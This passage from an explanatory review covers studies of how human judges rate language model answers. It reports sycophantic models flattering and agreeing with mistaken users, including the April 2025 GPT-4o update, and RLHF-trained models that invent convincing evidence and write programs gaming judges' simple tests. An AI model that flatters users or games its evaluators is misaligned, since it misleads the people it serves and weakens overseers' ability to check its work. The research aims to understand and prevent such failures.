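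In the main experiment, the researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers.

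Caution had the opposite effect. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These results exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% when models were told to be cautious.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but part of this could be because good answers may seem more assertive, rather than because assertiveness raises scores. The judges saw two answers at a time but scored each one separately, so the experiment doesn't show how many pairwise choices a bias toward assertiveness would change.

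Other flaws in an answer can affect how judges rate its accuracy, even when they are asked about accuracy separately from quality. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question, and judges marked these as less factually accurate, even though their instructions said to judge the facts independently of the question. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then let it affect their other judgments.

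The Russian translation study by Popov and colleagues suggests that better judges can find more of the errors. But the stricter judges in that study spent much longer on each passage, so it doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of time. Hosking and colleagues recommend training judges and rewarding them for accuracy, but didn't test this.

### Agreement with the user

Models are sycophantic when they agree with or flatter a user who would be better served by a correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied whether human preferences encourage this. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected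 people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢ · φᵢ))

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference between two scores. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did.

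Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though not always the best. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

A 56% win rate reflects a small effect on any one choice, but it corresponds to a lead of 42 Elo points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's text ranking. If Arena's voters reacted as strongly to some feature, a model could gain several places by having it when its rivals didn't.

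In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to each. One agreed convincingly with the user's mistake, and the other corrected it and explained why. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was deliberately difficult, since the researchers had selected each agreeable response from 4,096 candidates and judges couldn't look anything up.

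The judges in this experiment weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions, so they had less reason to enjoy the flattery. That should help, but a judge who doesn't know the facts can still find the wrong answer more convincing. Internet access might have helped with that, but no group in the experiment had it.

Newer evidence suggests the preference for agreement depends heavily on the source of the comparisons. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much responses in three datasets supported the user's claims. The table shows how the preferred responses compared with the rejected ones.

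| Source of comparisons | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena's visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with judges in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one response was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Unlike Sharma's analysis, these figures don't adjust for other differences between responses, so some of the more agreeable responses may have won for other reasons.

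People often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right, which is when agreement is the right response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter people. The Arena data are a partial exception. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, people preferred the more agreeable response 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, compared with 14 points for correct factual claims. In the Community Alignment data, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to mistaken moral claims.

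The researchers suggest using more representative judges and checking, before training, whether a dataset rewards agreement where it should reward correction. They didn't measure how much either step would help. The three datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as their judges, so the third dataset's better result can't be credited to its judges alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

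OpenAI learned how misleading users' approval can be when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

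Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but their job hadn't included looking for sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

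OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

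OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also decided to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early and give direct feedback. Problems with a model's behaviour would now be able to stop a launch even when users like the model. This gives experts a way to overrule a favourable comparison. But experts can be wrong too, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague feeling would also block good updates. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often its testers' doubts are justified.

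### Liked answers and useful ones

Later experiments have measured how flattering answers affect the people who like them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

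After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. They also felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In messages to the other person in a conflict, half of the participants who had received endorsing advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

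In separate experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues tested two changes that might have reduced the influence of flattery. Making the advice sound less human didn't affect how right people thought they were. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

The difference between the two models can't all be attributed to flattery, because the researchers compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral model. They also measured what participants intended to do about their real conflicts, not what they did, and some participants may have been in the right.

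People can recognise flattery, at least when it is strong and someone asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed with the same spread, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. A direct question about flattery could therefore be an easy addition to a comparison. But Fortune (2026) reports that participants in Cheng's research rated endorsing and disapproving answers as about equally objective, and that flattery affects people even when they recognise it.

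Making a model more flattering doesn't necessarily make people like it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. In tests with two possible answers, even the default version chose the answer matching the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time.

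The researchers challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions. The accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic. They also found the accurate version less satisfying than the others and trusted it less than the default. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these ratings.

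Hosking's crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more, but people in Naveed and Fain's study trusted a model less when it had been told to hold its position. Confidence may help an answer only when it doesn't contradict the user. The accurate version may also have disagreed in an unpleasant tone, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of the disagreement from that of the tone.

Another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on their emails, and an automated grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final drafts, so the lower ratings don't prove that the accurate version was more useful. The study tested factual questions, policy discussions and emails separately, so it doesn't show that people would choose a wrong answer over a right one.

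*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared people's preferences with what happened over a longer period. In the study, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

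In a separate trial, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the same three kinds of chatbot or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

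The difference is small, the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory, and people with the agreeable chatbot didn't spend less time with others. Still, ratings of each conversation would have given the opposite impression, because the agreeable chatbot was rated higher every time. Following people for weeks can reveal such effects but is far too slow for ranking hundreds of models.

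### Errors that judges accept

Training on human approval can also make a model's mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they knew the correct answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Experienced readers, including teachers and editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

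The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena or one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

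| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more of the models' outputs after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the second row, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

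The judges were still making an effort after the models were trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the outputs had changed. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's were more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree.

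The trained programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests, while the original model's program failed the first one.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The models tested had about 7 billion parameters and were weak at both tasks, and current models make fewer mistakes on problems like these. Developers also combine several kinds of reward, including whether answers are correct, as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows. The judges evaluated single outputs instead of choosing between two, so the results don't directly measure how often a wrong answer would win a comparison.

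The underlying problem remains when people can't check everything they have to judge. In 2025, Arena voters comparing much newer models picked the correct maths answer only 74% of the time. Wen's results are also a reason for caution about InstructGPT, because its remaining invented facts may have been more convincing and so harder for contractors to spot.

More time would probably help with the reading task. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people can answer these questions if they read carefully enough. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time, though, so their results don't show whether ten minutes would have been enough.

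Running the code helps judges more, but how much it helps depends on the tests. The judges could run every program, yet they still accepted almost half of the wrong ones after the model's training. The official test sets averaged 34 tests each, while the judges typically wrote only a few. Models trained directly on whether their outputs were correct became more accurate and misled people far less often. If a thorough check exists, it is therefore safer to use it as the reward than to ask people whether a program looks right.

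For work without such a check, Wen and colleagues suggest that models help judges by writing critiques, devising tests or debating each other. A critique could point a judge to the one sentence in a long answer that misrepresents the passage. But Wen and colleagues report that most research on these aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and their own study didn't either. The judge would also have to decide whether to believe the critique, which could be as persuasive and as wrong as the answer.
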